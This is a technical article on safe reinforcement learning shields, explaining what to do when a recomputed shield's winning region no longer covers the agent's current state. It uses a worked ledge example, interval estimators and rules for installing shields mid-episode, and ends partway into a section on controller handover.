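# What a shielded agent should do when a new shield no longer covers its current state

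## How a shield works and how a replacement can leave the agent uncovered

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent picks an action, the environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward, and the agent gradually learns which actions lead to high rewards. Nothing in this procedure stops the agent from trying something disastrous while it learns. A shield is a filter that guards against this at run time. In each situation, it allows only the actions after which the agent can still stay safe, according to a model of the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adopted the idea from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. Later work extended it to environments where some risk is unavoidable.

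A shield depends on its model, which in practice often has to be learned from data. As data accumulate, the people running the system will want to recompute the shield and replace the old one. If they do this partway through a task, the agent may be in a state that the old shield covered and the new one does not. The usual proofs that a shield works do not address this case.

### States, episodes and what counts as unsafe

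The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states with one initial state, a set of actions, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. Earlier states and actions don't affect that distribution. An episode is one run from the initial state until the task ends or the run reaches a step limit.

The safety specification is a list of unsafe states, and an episode is safe if the agent never enters one of them. More complex requirements can be expressed the same way. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a water tank whose valve, once opened or closed, must keep its setting for at least three seconds. If the state records how long ago the valve last moved, moving it too early leads to a state that can be listed as unsafe.

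### The winning region

A shield has to look ahead because, by the time the agent is next to an unsafe state, it may be too late to avoid it. The winning region is the set of states from which the shield can look ahead and find a way for the agent to stay safe. It comes in two versions.

For sure safety, the winning region W is the largest set of safe states in which the agent always has an action whose every possible outcome is also in W, however unlikely some of those outcomes are. The computation starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state in which each available action could lead into the set. When no more states can be added, the remaining states form W. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a delivery drone on a windy grid. In one obstacle-free cell next to a building, the drone can fly north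 or east, but the wind may push it into a wall either way, so the cell is not in W. An action can also be unsafe because of what could happen several steps later. For example, the water tank holds 100 litres, up to 2 litres flow in per second, and an open valve must stay open for three seconds, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres.

The shield for sure safety allows exactly those actions whose outcomes all lie in W. Alshiekh and colleagues prove by induction that it always allows at least one action. The episode begins in W, every state in W has an allowed action, and every allowed action leads back into W.

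Outside W, the same shield allows no actions. If a safe state outside W had an action whose outcomes were all in W, adding that state to W would give a larger set that also meets the definition, but W is the largest such set. The shield can list the permitted actions before each choice, or check the agent's choice afterwards and replace bad ones. Either way it has no permitted action to offer.

Sure safety is often too much to ask, because a drone in gusty wind may have no action without some remote chance of a crash. Probabilistic shields therefore accept a limited violation probability, which is the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The limit is the threshold θ. When the exact transition probabilities are unknown, the calculation uses a model set, meaning all transition probabilities compatible with the data at a stated confidence, and takes the worst case over that set:

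Q(s, a) = max over P in the model set of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summed over the next states s′

V(s) = min over actions a of Q(s, a)

V equals 1 in unsafe states and 0 in states where the agent is permanently safe. Q(s, a) is then the violation probability if the agent takes action a now and the safest available action at every later step, under the least favourable transition probabilities in the model set. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) gives these equations for the probability of staying safe, with the maximum and minimum exchanged.

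The probabilistic winning region is the set of states with V(s) ≤ θ, and the shield allows action a in state s if Q(s, a) ≤ θ. Outside the region, even the smallest Q(s, a) exceeds θ, so the shield again allows no actions. Galesloot and colleagues assume for their theorems that every state has a sufficiently safe action, and note that otherwise no shield exists. In practice, when a state has no such action, they let the agent take the actions that come closest to the threshold.

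With a probabilistic shield, an agent can leave the winning region even if its shield doesn't change, because a permitted action may have a small probability of leading to a bad state. The threshold also limits only the risk from the current state onward, so standard probabilistic shields do not keep the violation probability of a whole run below the threshold, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*.

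The remaining feature is the horizon, the number of steps the shield looks ahead. Over an unlimited future, even tiny risks add up to near certainty, so many shields only count risk over a fixed number of steps, and the winning region depends on that number. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of the horizon in an environment where the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. The road with the higher reward carries a risk of slipping at every step. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the trained agent took the risky road and 40.1 per cent of its episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, 0.0 per cent were unsafe.

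### From a learned model to a new shield

When the transition probabilities are unknown, they have to be estimated from the agent's experience. For every state and action, one counts how often each outcome followed and turns the counts into an interval for each transition, which is wider when there are fewer observations. Galesloot and colleagues choose the intervals so that, with a set confidence (90 per cent in their experiments), all of them contain the true probabilities at once. Their method assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible. Standard model-checking software then solves the equations, and the resulting values determine the shield. With the same confidence, V(s) is an upper bound on the true probability of a violation if the agent starts in s and acts as safely as it can.

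Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that with too few samples, the uncertainty is too large for any shield to meet the required level of safety. Brorholt and colleagues start with no data and recompute the model and the shield during training, by default every 1,000 episodes. Before the first update, their cautious shields found no action within the threshold most of the time. After one or two updates, this was uncommon in four of their five environments, except with the estimator that needs the most data. In three environments, the updates also caused the agent's reward to drop for a while, because the policy had adapted to a set of permitted actions that no longer applied.

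Brorholt and colleagues make every replacement between episodes. This is convenient because the agent is always in the initial state when a new shield takes over, and whoever installs the shield can check that one state beforehand. An agent with long episodes, or with a task that never ends, may not be able to wait. Some shields do change while the agent is acting. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) computes the shield for the agent's next decision while the agent is still carrying out the last one, and recomputes it, if time allows, when another player commits to a move. But the transition probabilities stay the same throughout, and the recomputation only accounts for what has happened in the meantime.

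From here on, a switch means replacing a shield computed from one learned model with a shield computed from another during an episode. The model set changes, so the values V(s) change, and so does the winning region. Under sure safety, the induction proves that an agent in the old region stays there, but not that its current state is in the new region. Probabilistic shields don't guarantee this either, since the agent can drift out of the region even without a switch.

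A state is uncertified with respect to a shield if it lies outside that shield's winning region. This does not mean that an accident is close. The true violation probability there may be far above θ, or it may be well below θ with intervals still too wide to prove it.

### The ledge

The following example uses illustrative numbers to show how an agent covered by one shield can be left uncovered by the next. An agent stands on a ledge, L, where it can retreat or continue. Retreating leads either to a depot, D, or to a fall, F. Continuing leads either to a corridor, C, or to F. In the corridor, the agent can be careful or take a shortcut, and either action ends in D or F. Once the agent reaches D, it stays safe. F is the only unsafe state, and θ is 0.10. Every episode from L ends within two steps, so the horizon doesn't affect the result.

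Each action has two possible outcomes, one of them F, so the worst model in the set gives F the highest probability the interval allows and the other outcome the rest. Only the upper bound on falling matters for each action. The table gives this bound and the resulting Q(s, a) for the old and the new model.

| State | Action | Bound on falling in this step, old | Bound on falling in this step, new | Q(s, a), old | Q(s, a), new |
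|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | retreat | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| L | continue | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.2775 | 0.1164 |
| C | careful | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| C | shortcut | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Three of the four actions lead straight to D or F, so their Q is the bound itself. "Continue" needs a calculation because an agent that survives the first step still has to get out of the corridor. Under the old model, both actions in C have a bound of 0.15, so V(C) = 0.15. On the ledge, Q is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.2775 for continuing and 0.08 for retreating. V(L) is the smaller value, 0.08, which is within the threshold. The old winning region therefore contains L and D but not C, and the old shield allows only retreating on the ledge.

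Under the new model, the bounds for the corridor are lower, which can result from more data, and the bound for retreating is higher, which can result from a few observed falls. V(C) is now 0.06, so the corridor lies inside the new region. The new shield also permits the shortcut there, because the shortcut's value exactly equals the threshold. Under the strict inequality that Galesloot and colleagues use in their formula, the shield would block it. On the ledge, retreating has a value of 0.14, and continuing has a value of 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.1164, provided that the agent is careful once it reaches the corridor. So V(L) = 0.1164, which is above 0.10, and the ledge is uncertified.

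The new winning region is C and D, which shares only the depot with the old one. A shield for sure safety would not help under either model, because every action in L and C can end in a fall, so its winning region would be D alone.

Suppose the shield is replaced while the agent is on the ledge. The old shield permitted one action there, retreating, and the new shield permits none. The ledge has no action for waiting, so the agent must either retreat or continue, though neither choice meets the threshold under the new model. The bound on the risk of retreating has risen from 0.08 to 0.14. Continuing, which the old shield blocked at 0.2775, is now the less dangerous choice at 0.1164. It leads to a corridor where the new shield works again, with a risk of at most 0.06 on the way.

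## Finding out why the state lost its certificate

The best next action for the agent on the ledge depends on why the new shield permits none. If a few unlucky falls raised the risk bound for retreating, the old shield may be as good as before, and the agent can retreat as planned. If the rock has started to crumble, retreating may be the worst choice. The list of permitted actions is empty in both cases. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes a software library for shielding, calls every state without a sufficiently safe action "dangerous", whatever the reason.

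Five checks, run in the order below, narrow down the cause. They require a record of the old shield, including its settings, its model and the transition counts behind the model. A system that overwrites these when it installs a new shield can't run the checks. The order matters because comparing the two models explains little if somebody also lowered the threshold.

### A state the old shield never covered

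The easiest check is to look up V(s) for the current state under the old model. If that value was already above θ, the switch did not cause the problem.

A permitted action can lead to such a state by bad luck. Suppose θ is 0.10 and an action leads to permanent safety nine times in ten, and otherwise to a state where even the best action carries a risk of 0.5 (V = 0.5). The action's Q is 0.05, so the shield allows it.

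Exploration can also take an agent into a state the shield doesn't cover. At each step, the agents of Brorholt and colleagues have a 5 per cent chance of picking a random action from all actions, including those the shield forbids. This is deliberate, because an agent confined to permitted actions tends to stop exploring once the shield has found one acceptable route. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one such random pick is 99.4 per cent. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, let the agent explore only among permitted actions. If a system explores outside the shield, its log should mark those steps.

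When the old value was above θ, going back to the old shield does not help, because it permits no action here either. The agent needs to choose the least dangerous action, and the new model is normally the better basis for that choice because it uses more data.

Even a value below θ doesn't account for the risk the agent has already taken. In an example by Heck and colleagues, an action keeps the total risk within 0.1 only if the agent took the safer of two actions earlier, and the current state doesn't show which one it took.

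### New rules instead of new data

Besides the data, the winning region depends on the threshold, the horizon, the list of unsafe states and the abstraction (the features of the environment that the model's states record). To find out whether a change in one of these settings is responsible, one can recompute the shield with the new data and the old settings. If this shield covers the state, the change in settings caused the loss.

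Lowering θ, lengthening the horizon or adding unsafe states can only remove states from the winning region, and the opposite changes can only add them. New data and new settings can also combine to make a state lose its certificate. If new data raise V(s) from 0.08 to 0.09 and the designer lowers θ from 0.10 to 0.085, the state is no longer covered, though either change alone would have left it covered. It therefore helps to run the old data with the new settings too.

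A changed abstraction is harder to trace, because the agent's situation may correspond to a different state in the new model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* recommends keeping only the features relevant to the safety specification, so a new safety requirement can change the set of states. It also describes replacing probabilities with an adversary's choices, which gives worst-case guarantees. On the ledge, where either action can end in a fall, that would raise the value of both actions to 1 without any new observations.

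Tappler and colleagues relearn the whole model between episodes, once every 1,000 training episodes. Their algorithm arranges all recorded episodes in a tree and merges branches whose continuations don't differ statistically, so the number of states and their meaning can both change. Finding the agent's place in a new model during an episode would require replaying that episode's observations and actions from the start, which is possible because such a sequence identifies a single path in their models.

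During training, they assume that an action nobody has tried in a state leaves the agent where it is. For the final shield, they recommend assuming that it leads to a violation. If a state's only safe-looking action is an untried one, this change alone removes the state from the winning region. Their own shield wouldn't reveal the loss, because it compares each action with the best one available and so always permits something. A shield with an absolute threshold θ would reveal it.

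If a changed setting caused the loss, the old certificate is still true on its own terms, because nothing has contradicted its claim that the risk within the old horizon is at most the old θ. Whoever changed the setting decides whether the agent may finish the episode under the old certificate. A stricter threshold can often wait until the end of the task, but a correction to the list of unsafe states usually can't, because the old shield might lead the agent into a hazard that the designer has just discovered.

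### A transition that should have been impossible

A model also determines which transitions are possible. If the agent observes a transition that has probability 0 in every model in the old set, that observation refutes the old set and the shield based on it, however high the set's stated confidence was. The same is true if the old set treats one outcome as certain and the agent observes another.

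For sure safety, data can remove a state from the winning region W only by changing the transition graph, because W depends on the graph and the unsafe states, not on the transition probabilities. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the graph is known, as Galesloot and colleagues do. Impossible transitions keep probability 0, certain ones keep probability 1, and the interval for every other transition has a lower bound above 0. Under this assumption, re-estimating the probabilities cannot change W. If a sure-safety shield still loses a state, somebody changed a setting or the software contains an error.

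When the graph is built from data, one rare slip can add a transition that removes many states from W at once, because W is computed backwards from the unsafe states.

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) have the agent rule out incorrect models as it acts. It starts with several candidate models, each written as differential equations together with a control program. Each model has a monitor that checks whether every observed step fits it. The agent drops any model that fails this check and may take only actions that are safe under all the remaining models, so dropping a model never removes a permitted action. One version of the algorithm prefers actions that are likely to rule models out.

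Their definition requires every state to have an action that is safe under all remaining models, and the ledge has no such action. If the last model fails, every action trivially qualifies, so an implementation has to treat an empty set of models as an alarm.

In general, the agent should not rely on a refuted shield. The narrow exception is when the unexpected transition occurred in a part of the environment that the agent can no longer reach with permitted actions. The current state's certificate depends only on transitions the agent can reach that way, so its proof is intact. Still, a mistake in one part of the transition graph is a reason to doubt the rest.

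### Nested model sets

If the settings are the same and nothing has refuted the old model, the cause must lie in the estimated probabilities. The next check is whether the new model set is contained in the old one, because if it is, no certified state can lose its certificate.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps left before the horizon. With no steps left, V is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere under both sets. Suppose that with k steps left, the new V is no larger than the old V in any state. With k + 1 steps left, the new Q(s, a) is a maximum over fewer models, and the V values in the sum inside the maximum are no larger. So the new Q(s, a) is at most the old one for every action, and the same holds for V(s). A state with V(s) ≤ θ before the switch therefore still has V(s) ≤ θ afterwards, and every action the old shield permitted is still permitted.

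So when a state loses its certificate because of new data, at least one transition's new interval extends beyond its old one. A program can list these transitions. If there are none, the cause is either a software error or a rounding difference in the solver. Rounding matters when V(s) is very close to θ.

In practice, new intervals often extend beyond the old ones. Suppose a state has a single action, which either makes the agent permanently safe or slips into an unsafe state. V(s) is then the upper bound on the probability of slipping. The action slipped 6 times in its first 100 tries and 9 times in the next 50, for a total of 15 slips in 150 tries.

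| Estimator | Upper bound after 6 slips in 100 | Upper bound after 15 slips in 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.060 | 0.100 |
| Linearly updating interval | 0.145 | 0.157 |
| Hoeffding interval, recomputed | 0.223 | 0.233 |
| Hoeffding interval, intersected with the old one | 0.223 | 0.223 |

A point estimate is a single number, here the observed frequency, and gives a model set with one member. One such set lies inside another only if the two are identical, so any change in the estimate breaks the nesting. With θ = 0.08, the state is lost. Brorholt and colleagues smooth their point estimates by adding imaginary observations to each outcome, but any change in a smoothed estimate still breaks the nesting.

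Linearly updating intervals, which Suilen and colleagues introduced for learning such models, start from a prior interval and a prior strength n, the number of observations the prior is worth. After N new tries with k slips, the new upper bound is

(n × old upper bound + k) / (n + N)

and the lower bound follows the same formula. The strength is a range. The update uses its upper end if the new data agree with the old interval and its lower end if they conflict, so conflicting data count for more. Suilen and colleagues start with an interval from 0.0001 to 0.9999 and a strength of 5 to 10. The first 100 tries then give an upper bound of (10 × 0.9999 + 6) / 110 = 0.1454. In the next 50 tries, the slip frequency is 0.18, which is above that bound. The update uses the lower strength, now 105, and gives (105 × 0.1454 + 9) / 155 = 0.157. The interval has become narrower but has moved up, and with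 θ = 0.15 the state is lost.

This flexibility helps learning, because later data can correct an interval that has missed the true probability. But *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) notes that a model learned this way is not guaranteed to include the true one, so a shield built on it has no stated confidence level, even if it works well in experiments.

Hoeffding intervals do have one. For an error probability γ and N tries, the interval extends on either side of the observed frequency by

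√(ln(2/γ) / 2N)

With γ = 0.01, this is 0.163 after 100 tries and 0.133 after 150. Adding the observed frequencies of 0.06 and 0.10 gives upper bounds of 0.223 and 0.233. With θ = 0.23, the state therefore had a certificate after 100 tries but has none after 150. Both intervals start at practically zero, so the new one contains the old one, and the 50 extra observations have enlarged the model set.

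### Intersecting the intervals

The remedy is to keep only the probabilities that lie in both intervals. The upper bound is then the smaller of the two, 0.223, and the state remains certified. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) does this in an algorithm for a rover exploring unknown terrain. The algorithm intersects each new confidence interval for a location's safety with all the earlier ones, so the set of locations it classifies as safe does not shrink.

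The intersection contains the true probability only if both intervals do, so if each interval has a 0.01 chance of missing it, the intersection can have up to a 0.02 chance. Allowing each interval an error of 0.005 would keep the total at 0.01, but the first interval would then reach 0.233 and the state would never have had a certificate. This problem gets worse with more updates.

A confidence sequence avoids the accumulation. It is a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − α, all contain the true value, however long the series runs. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) point out in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* that the intersections of such intervals also form a confidence sequence, so one can assume that the intervals are nested. This requires somewhat wider intervals at the start. Linearly updating intervals have no associated error probability,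 so no comparable argument supports intersecting them.

Intersecting the old and new models would restore the ledge's old certificate. The smaller upper bound for retreating is 0.08, from the old model, and the smaller bounds for continuing and for being careful in the corridor are both 0.06, from the new one. So V(L) is 0.08 and V(C) is 0.06. A shield built from the intersection covers the ledge, the corridor and the depot, while each of the original shields covered only two of the three.

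This works only if the old and new intervals overlap. If the new interval for retreating runs from 0.09 to 0.14 and the old one ended at 0.08, no probability lies in both. Either one of the intervals missed the true value, or the true value has changed.

### Noise or a changed environment

Confidence intervals of this kind assume that the true probabilities are fixed, which often isn't the case. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, study systems whose friction, mass or gravity can differ between episodes and can't be observed by the agent. Their shield continually infers the current dynamics from recent transitions and adjusts the permitted actions. In such a system, the shield can stop permitting an action during an episode only because it has inferred that the floor is slippery.

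Suilen and colleagues tested a sudden change on a chain of 30 states. They swapped the transition probabilities after between 100 and 100,000 runs, which reversed the best action. Of the methods they compared, only linearly updating intervals led to the best strategy both before and after the swap. They capped the prior strength so that old data never counted for more than a fixed number of observations, and lower caps led to faster adaptation. They left Hoeffding intervals out of this experiment because the guarantees "lose all meaning" when the distribution changes.

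One can separate change from noise by checking whether the intersection of the intervals in a confidence sequence becomes empty. If nothing changes, all the intervals contain the same true value with probability at least 1 − α, so their intersection is empty with probability at most α. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) uses this as a test for change but shows that it can be slow. Each interval pools all the data since the start, so new observations shift it slowly after a long stable period. The delay grows with the square root of the number of observations before the change, so a history a hundred times longer makes detection about ten times slower.

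Shekhar and Ramdas therefore start a new confidence sequence with every observation and declare a change when the intervals from all the sequences no longer share a value. If nothing changes, the average time until a false alarm is at least 1/α observations, or 1,000 for α = 0.001. If a probability shifts by Δ, the detection delay is at most of the order of log(1/(αΔ))/Δ², provided enough observations came before the change. Their stricter version keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below α, but its delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. A model with hundreds of uncertain transitions needs one such test for each, so the designer has to divide α among them.

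The slipping action slipped in 6 per cent of the first 100 tries and 18 per cent of the next 50, which looks like a change. But a Hoeffding interval from the last 50 tries alone runs from 0 to 0.41, so it overlaps the old interval, which ends at 0.223. If the true rate is now 0.18, more tries won't help, because 0.18 lies inside the old interval. If the rate had jumped to 0.40, the intervals would separate after about 85 tries at that rate, or more with confidence sequences. An agent rarely repeats one action in one state that often within an episode. An empty intersection is therefore good evidence of a change, but an overlap is only weak evidence against one. Other information, such as a wind sensor or an operator who has just loaded the drone with a parcel, may settle the question much sooner.

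If the environment has changed, the old certificate is no longer valid. The new shield is also suspect if its counts mix observations from before and after the change. Intersecting the intervals would preserve outdated bounds, and *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) recommends intervals without intersection when the quantity itself varies over time. Restarting the counts removes the outdated data, but the same paper warns that an estimate can go from precise to "knowing almost nothing" in one step. The intervals are then so wide that few states, if any, meet the threshold, and the agent has to act without a certificate for a while.

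### Causes and admissible responses

| Cause | Sign | Admissible response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent left the old winning region before the switch | V(s) > θ under the old model and old settings | Take the least dangerous action; the old shield is no help here |
| Changed threshold, horizon, unsafe states or abstraction | The state is covered when the new data are run with the old settings | Finish under the old shield if its standard is still acceptable; not if the change corrects a missed hazard |
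| Wrong transition graph | The agent observed a transition that the old model excluded | Drop the old shield and rebuild it on the corrected graph; take the least dangerous action if the state is still uncertified |
| Estimation noise | Some new intervals reach beyond the old ones, but all overlap | Rebuild the shield from the intersected intervals if they have a joint confidence level, or keep the old shield where it still holds |
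| Changed environment | An intersection is empty, or outside information points to a change | Drop the old shield, discard the outdated counts and take the least dangerous action until the new data support a certificate |
| Software error or rounding | The new model set lies inside the old one, yet the state is lost | Keep the old shield and correct the computation |

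## Keeping the old shield until the switch is safe

A state that the new shield does not certify may still be safe enough. Under the old certificate for the current state s, the agent has a strategy whose violation probability is at most V(s), and so at most θ, in every environment in the old model set. If the true environment is in that set, this bound holds regardless of the result of a later computation from other data.

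When the new shield has no certificate for the current state, every strategy has at least one environment in the new model set where the violation probability exceeds θ. The true environment may not be one of these. For example, if the new interval for the probability of falling during a retreat from the ledge is 0.05 to 0.14, the set includes environments where retreating fails 5 times in 100 and others where it fails 14 times in 100. The shield withholds the certificate because of the riskier environments.

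The old shield's guarantee depends on its type. Under sure safety, the agent stays in the old winning region until the episode ends, whichever permitted actions it takes. With a threshold, the bound V(s) applies only to the safest strategy. An agent that chooses freely among the permitted actions can accumulate more risk than θ, as Heck and colleagues showed. To keep the bound once the new shield no longer covers the state, the agent must take the action with the lowest old Q at every step. On the ledge this changes nothing, because the old shield permits only retreating.

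A certificate with a 100-step lookahead covers the rest of an episode with 80 steps left, but not one with 300 left. The safest action can depend on how many steps remain, so the agent should use the values for 80 remaining steps, then for 79, and so on. If it instead uses the 100-step values at every step, the certificate no longer guarantees the bound for the rest of the episode.

### Three rules for installing a new shield

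The simplest rule is to use one shield per episode.

```
ONE SHIELD PER EPISODE
at the start of an episode:
    if V_new(initial state) ≤ θ:
        active ← new shield
at every step:
    if an observation refutes the active model: drop the active shield
    otherwise: allow the actions that the active shield permits
```

An agent that follows this rule never has to switch shields during an episode, but it must wait to use new knowledge. If the episode lasts a month, the agent may take that long to correct an overly optimistic risk estimate, unless the new data refute the old model.

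An agent that can't wait that long can test at every step whether it has reached the new winning region.

```
WAIT FOR THE NEW REGION
at every step, before the agent acts in state s:
    if an observation refutes the old model: drop the old shield
    if a new shield is ready and V_new(s) ≤ θ:
        active ← new shield
    allow the actions that the active shield permits in s
```

Under sure safety, this membership test is enough to keep the agent safe for the whole episode, provided that both models include every transition that can really happen and list the same unsafe states. The agent stays in the old winning region until the test succeeds and in the new one afterwards. With a threshold θ, the test ensures only that, from the switch onwards, the agent has a strategy whose risk is at most θ under the new model. To stay within θ, the agent has to take the action with the lowest new Q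 at every step. Any risk it took before the switch is additional.

The test has two weaknesses. An agent under a probabilistic shield can drift out of the old region before it reaches the new one, and then neither shield covers it. The wait may also never end, because the old shield isn't designed to steer the agent into the new region. A drone could circle for hours in an area that only the old shield covers. The designer can limit the wait, but must then decide what the drone does when the limit expires.

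The remaining rule avoids the wait by building a third shield from the intervals that the two models have in common.

```
INTERSECT THE MODEL SETS
for every uncertain transition the agent can still reach:
    lower ← the larger of the old and new lower bounds
    upper ← the smaller of the old and new upper bounds
    if lower > upper: report a conflict and stop
for every state and action concerned:
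    if the lower bounds add up to more than 1,
    or the upper bounds add up to less than 1:
        report a conflict and stop
compute V and Q from the intersected intervals
if V(s) ≤ θ: install the shield with these values
```

The check on the sums is necessary because the intersected intervals may not allow any probability distribution, even if the old and new intervals overlap for every outcome. Suppose an action has three outcomes. The old upper bounds are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, the new ones are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and the lower bounds are small enough for each pair of intervals to overlap. After the intersection, all three upper bounds are 0.3, which add up to only 0.9, so the probabilities cannot sum to 1.

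If the intersection isn't empty, it lies inside both model sets, so by the induction for nested sets its V(s) is no higher than the old or the new value in any state. The intersected shield therefore covers every state that at least one of the two shields covers, and sometimes more. Suppose an action leads either to safety or to an icy patch, and crossing the patch leads either to safety or to a fall. The old upper bounds are 0.5 for reaching the patch and 0.3 for falling on it, and the new ones are 0.3 and 0.5. Both models give a risk of 0.15, which is above a threshold of 0.10. The intersection gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so its shield covers a state that neither of the other two covers.

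This certificate holds only if both model sets contain the true model, whereas the old shield relies only on the old set containing it. The two models must also have the same states, possible transitions and unsafe states.

### The ledge with two different new intervals

On the ledge, the old interval for the probability of falling during a retreat is 0 to 0.08. Suppose first that the new interval is 0.05 to 0.14 and all other bounds are unchanged. The value of continuing is still 0.1164 under the new model, so V(L) is 0.1164 and the membership test fails.

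All three rules lead the agent to retreat here. With one shield per episode, it finishes the episode under the old shield. With the membership test, if the agent reaches the depot, the test succeeds and the new shield takes over after one step. Intersecting the intervals again restores the value of 0.08, so the agent can install the intersected shield while it is still on the ledge. That shield permits retreating at 0.08 and blocks continuing at 0.1164.

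If the old interval is wrong and only the new one contains the true value, the agent has chosen the action with the worse bound, 0.14 for retreating compared with 0.1164 for continuing. This possible loss of 0.0236 is small because the two actions on the ledge are similarly risky. Keeping the old shield can lead to a much larger loss when the alternative is nearly safe.

Now suppose the new interval runs from 0.09 to 0.17. It does not overlap the old one, so their intersection is empty, which signals a conflict. The new model still gives V(L) = 0.1164, because the least dangerous action there is to continue. Without the check for refutation, the other two rules would make the agent retreat, relying on the 0.08 certificate. If the new interval is right, the true risk is at least 0.09, so the certificate is false.

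The conflict removes the reason for trusting the old bound over the new one, though it doesn't show which interval is wrong. The agent should then stop relying on the old shield and compare the actions using the best data available.

The rule stops allowing the agent to keep its certificate once the new lower bound rises above 0.08, and a few more falls may be enough to cause that. A very narrow overlap is therefore a reason for caution, even though the agent can still keep its certificate.

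### What to store and when to install

To keep the old shield, the system must store the old values of Q for every state the agent could still reach, not just the list of permitted actions in the current state. If the horizon is finite, it needs separate values for each number of remaining steps. For the largest environment of Brorholt and colleagues, which has 2,000 states, a lookahead of 100 steps means 200,000 values per action. The intersection also requires the old interval and its error probability for every transition, since the system can't reconstruct the intervals from Q.

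The record should also include the agent's unfinished duties. In the water tank, an open valve must stay open for three seconds. Suppose the shield is replaced one second after the valve opens, and the new model's state has a fresh timer or none. The new shield might then let the agent close the valve immediately, or require three more seconds instead of two. Both are errors, even though the water level is the same under both models.

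The agent keeps acting while a new shield is being computed, so the membership test must use the agent's state when the new shield is installed, not its state when the computation began. The test and the replacement must also happen between the same two actions. Otherwise the agent may take an action that the old shield permitted in a state that only the new shield covers.

Computing a new shield can take a negligible amount of time or many steps. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) reports computation times for a shield that overrides a traffic light at a junction with four roads. The model counts the waiting cars on each road up to a limit. The computation took 0.063 seconds with a limit of 4 cars and 15.5 seconds with a limit of 30. The simulation advances in one-second steps, so with the higher limit the junction would move on by about 15 steps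 before the new shield was ready.

The old shield can stay active while the computer works out the new one, so a slow computation doesn't by itself leave the agent uncovered. An agent with no old shield has a harder problem. Könighofer and colleagues, whose shield computes the risks for the next decision in advance, can't guarantee that the computation finishes in time. They recommend their method only where the agent has an alternative such as waiting, which it doesn't have on the ledge.

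Computing in advance is also difficult because the agent's next state is uncertain. Könighofer and colleagues average each option's risk over the possible next decision states, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an option has a risk of 0.02 in one state and 0.16 in another, equally likely state. The average is 0.09, which is within a threshold of 0.10, but an agent that arrives in the second state faces a risk of 0.16. A final test in the actual state detects that this risk exceeds the threshold.

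### When published methods replace their shields

Most published methods avoid the problem by replacing shields between episodes, as Brorholt and colleagues do. They also compared replacement intervals from 250 to 2,000 episodes. In an environment where one aircraft must avoid another, the final policy was unsafe in 12.9 per cent of episodes when they replaced the shield every 250 episodes, and in 7.0 per cent when they replaced it every 2,000.

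In another environment, where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the unsafe share rose from 0.0 to 8.2 per cent over the same range. The safer agent, whose shield was replaced frequently, earned a slightly negative reward, while the agent with rare replacements earned 12.92. Waiting for the next episode can therefore be a good or bad choice, even when a new shield is available much earlier.

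Tappler and colleagues also replace their shields between episodes. Each episode starts with both the environment and the learned model in their initial states, so there is no need to work out which state of a relearned model the agent is in.

Pranger and colleagues replace the shield during a run. In their traffic simulation, after an initial phase of 1,000 time steps, they build a new model and a new shield every 500 steps and deploy the shield immediately. They do not test the current state first, and they don't need to, because their shield minimises a long-run average cost that combines the imbalance between the queues with a penalty for overriding the controller. Such a shield has a best action in every state, so there is no winning region for the agent to leave. *Benchmarking for Adaptive Shielding* (Deixelberger, 2021), the master's thesis whose results went into that work, distinguishes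 these "optimal" shields from safety shields because optimal shields are meant to prevent actions that harm performance.

After traffic on one road increased sharply, total waiting times were orders of magnitude lower at the shielded junction than at the unshielded one. This is evidence that a system can replace shields mid-run without disrupting the agent's work, but it doesn't show that doing so preserves a safety guarantee, because the experiment didn't involve one.

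The controller can find the agent's state in an updated traffic model without replaying past observations, which would help a safety shield as well. Each update can raise the maximum number of cars the model counts on each road. In one run, these limits grew from 3 cars on each of the four roads to 9, 7, 11 and 4. The controller always observes the actual queues, so it only has to cap their lengths at the new limits.

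Könighofer and colleagues also recompute during the run, after another player's decision, but with an unchanged model. An option with a risk of exactly 0 keeps that value whatever the other player does, while an option with a positive risk can become more dangerous when an unfavourable possibility comes true. An agent can therefore lose a certificate during an episode even when the model is correct and does not change. Here the old shield is the wrong one to keep, because it does not account for what the other player has done.

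### Handing over unfinished duties

Outside reinforcement learning, researchers have studied in more detail how to replace a running controller. Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a logical specification, such as "every request eventually receives a grant". The standard method assumes the controller starts from the beginning, but in a power plant or a bank, a new controller has to take over from one that is already running.

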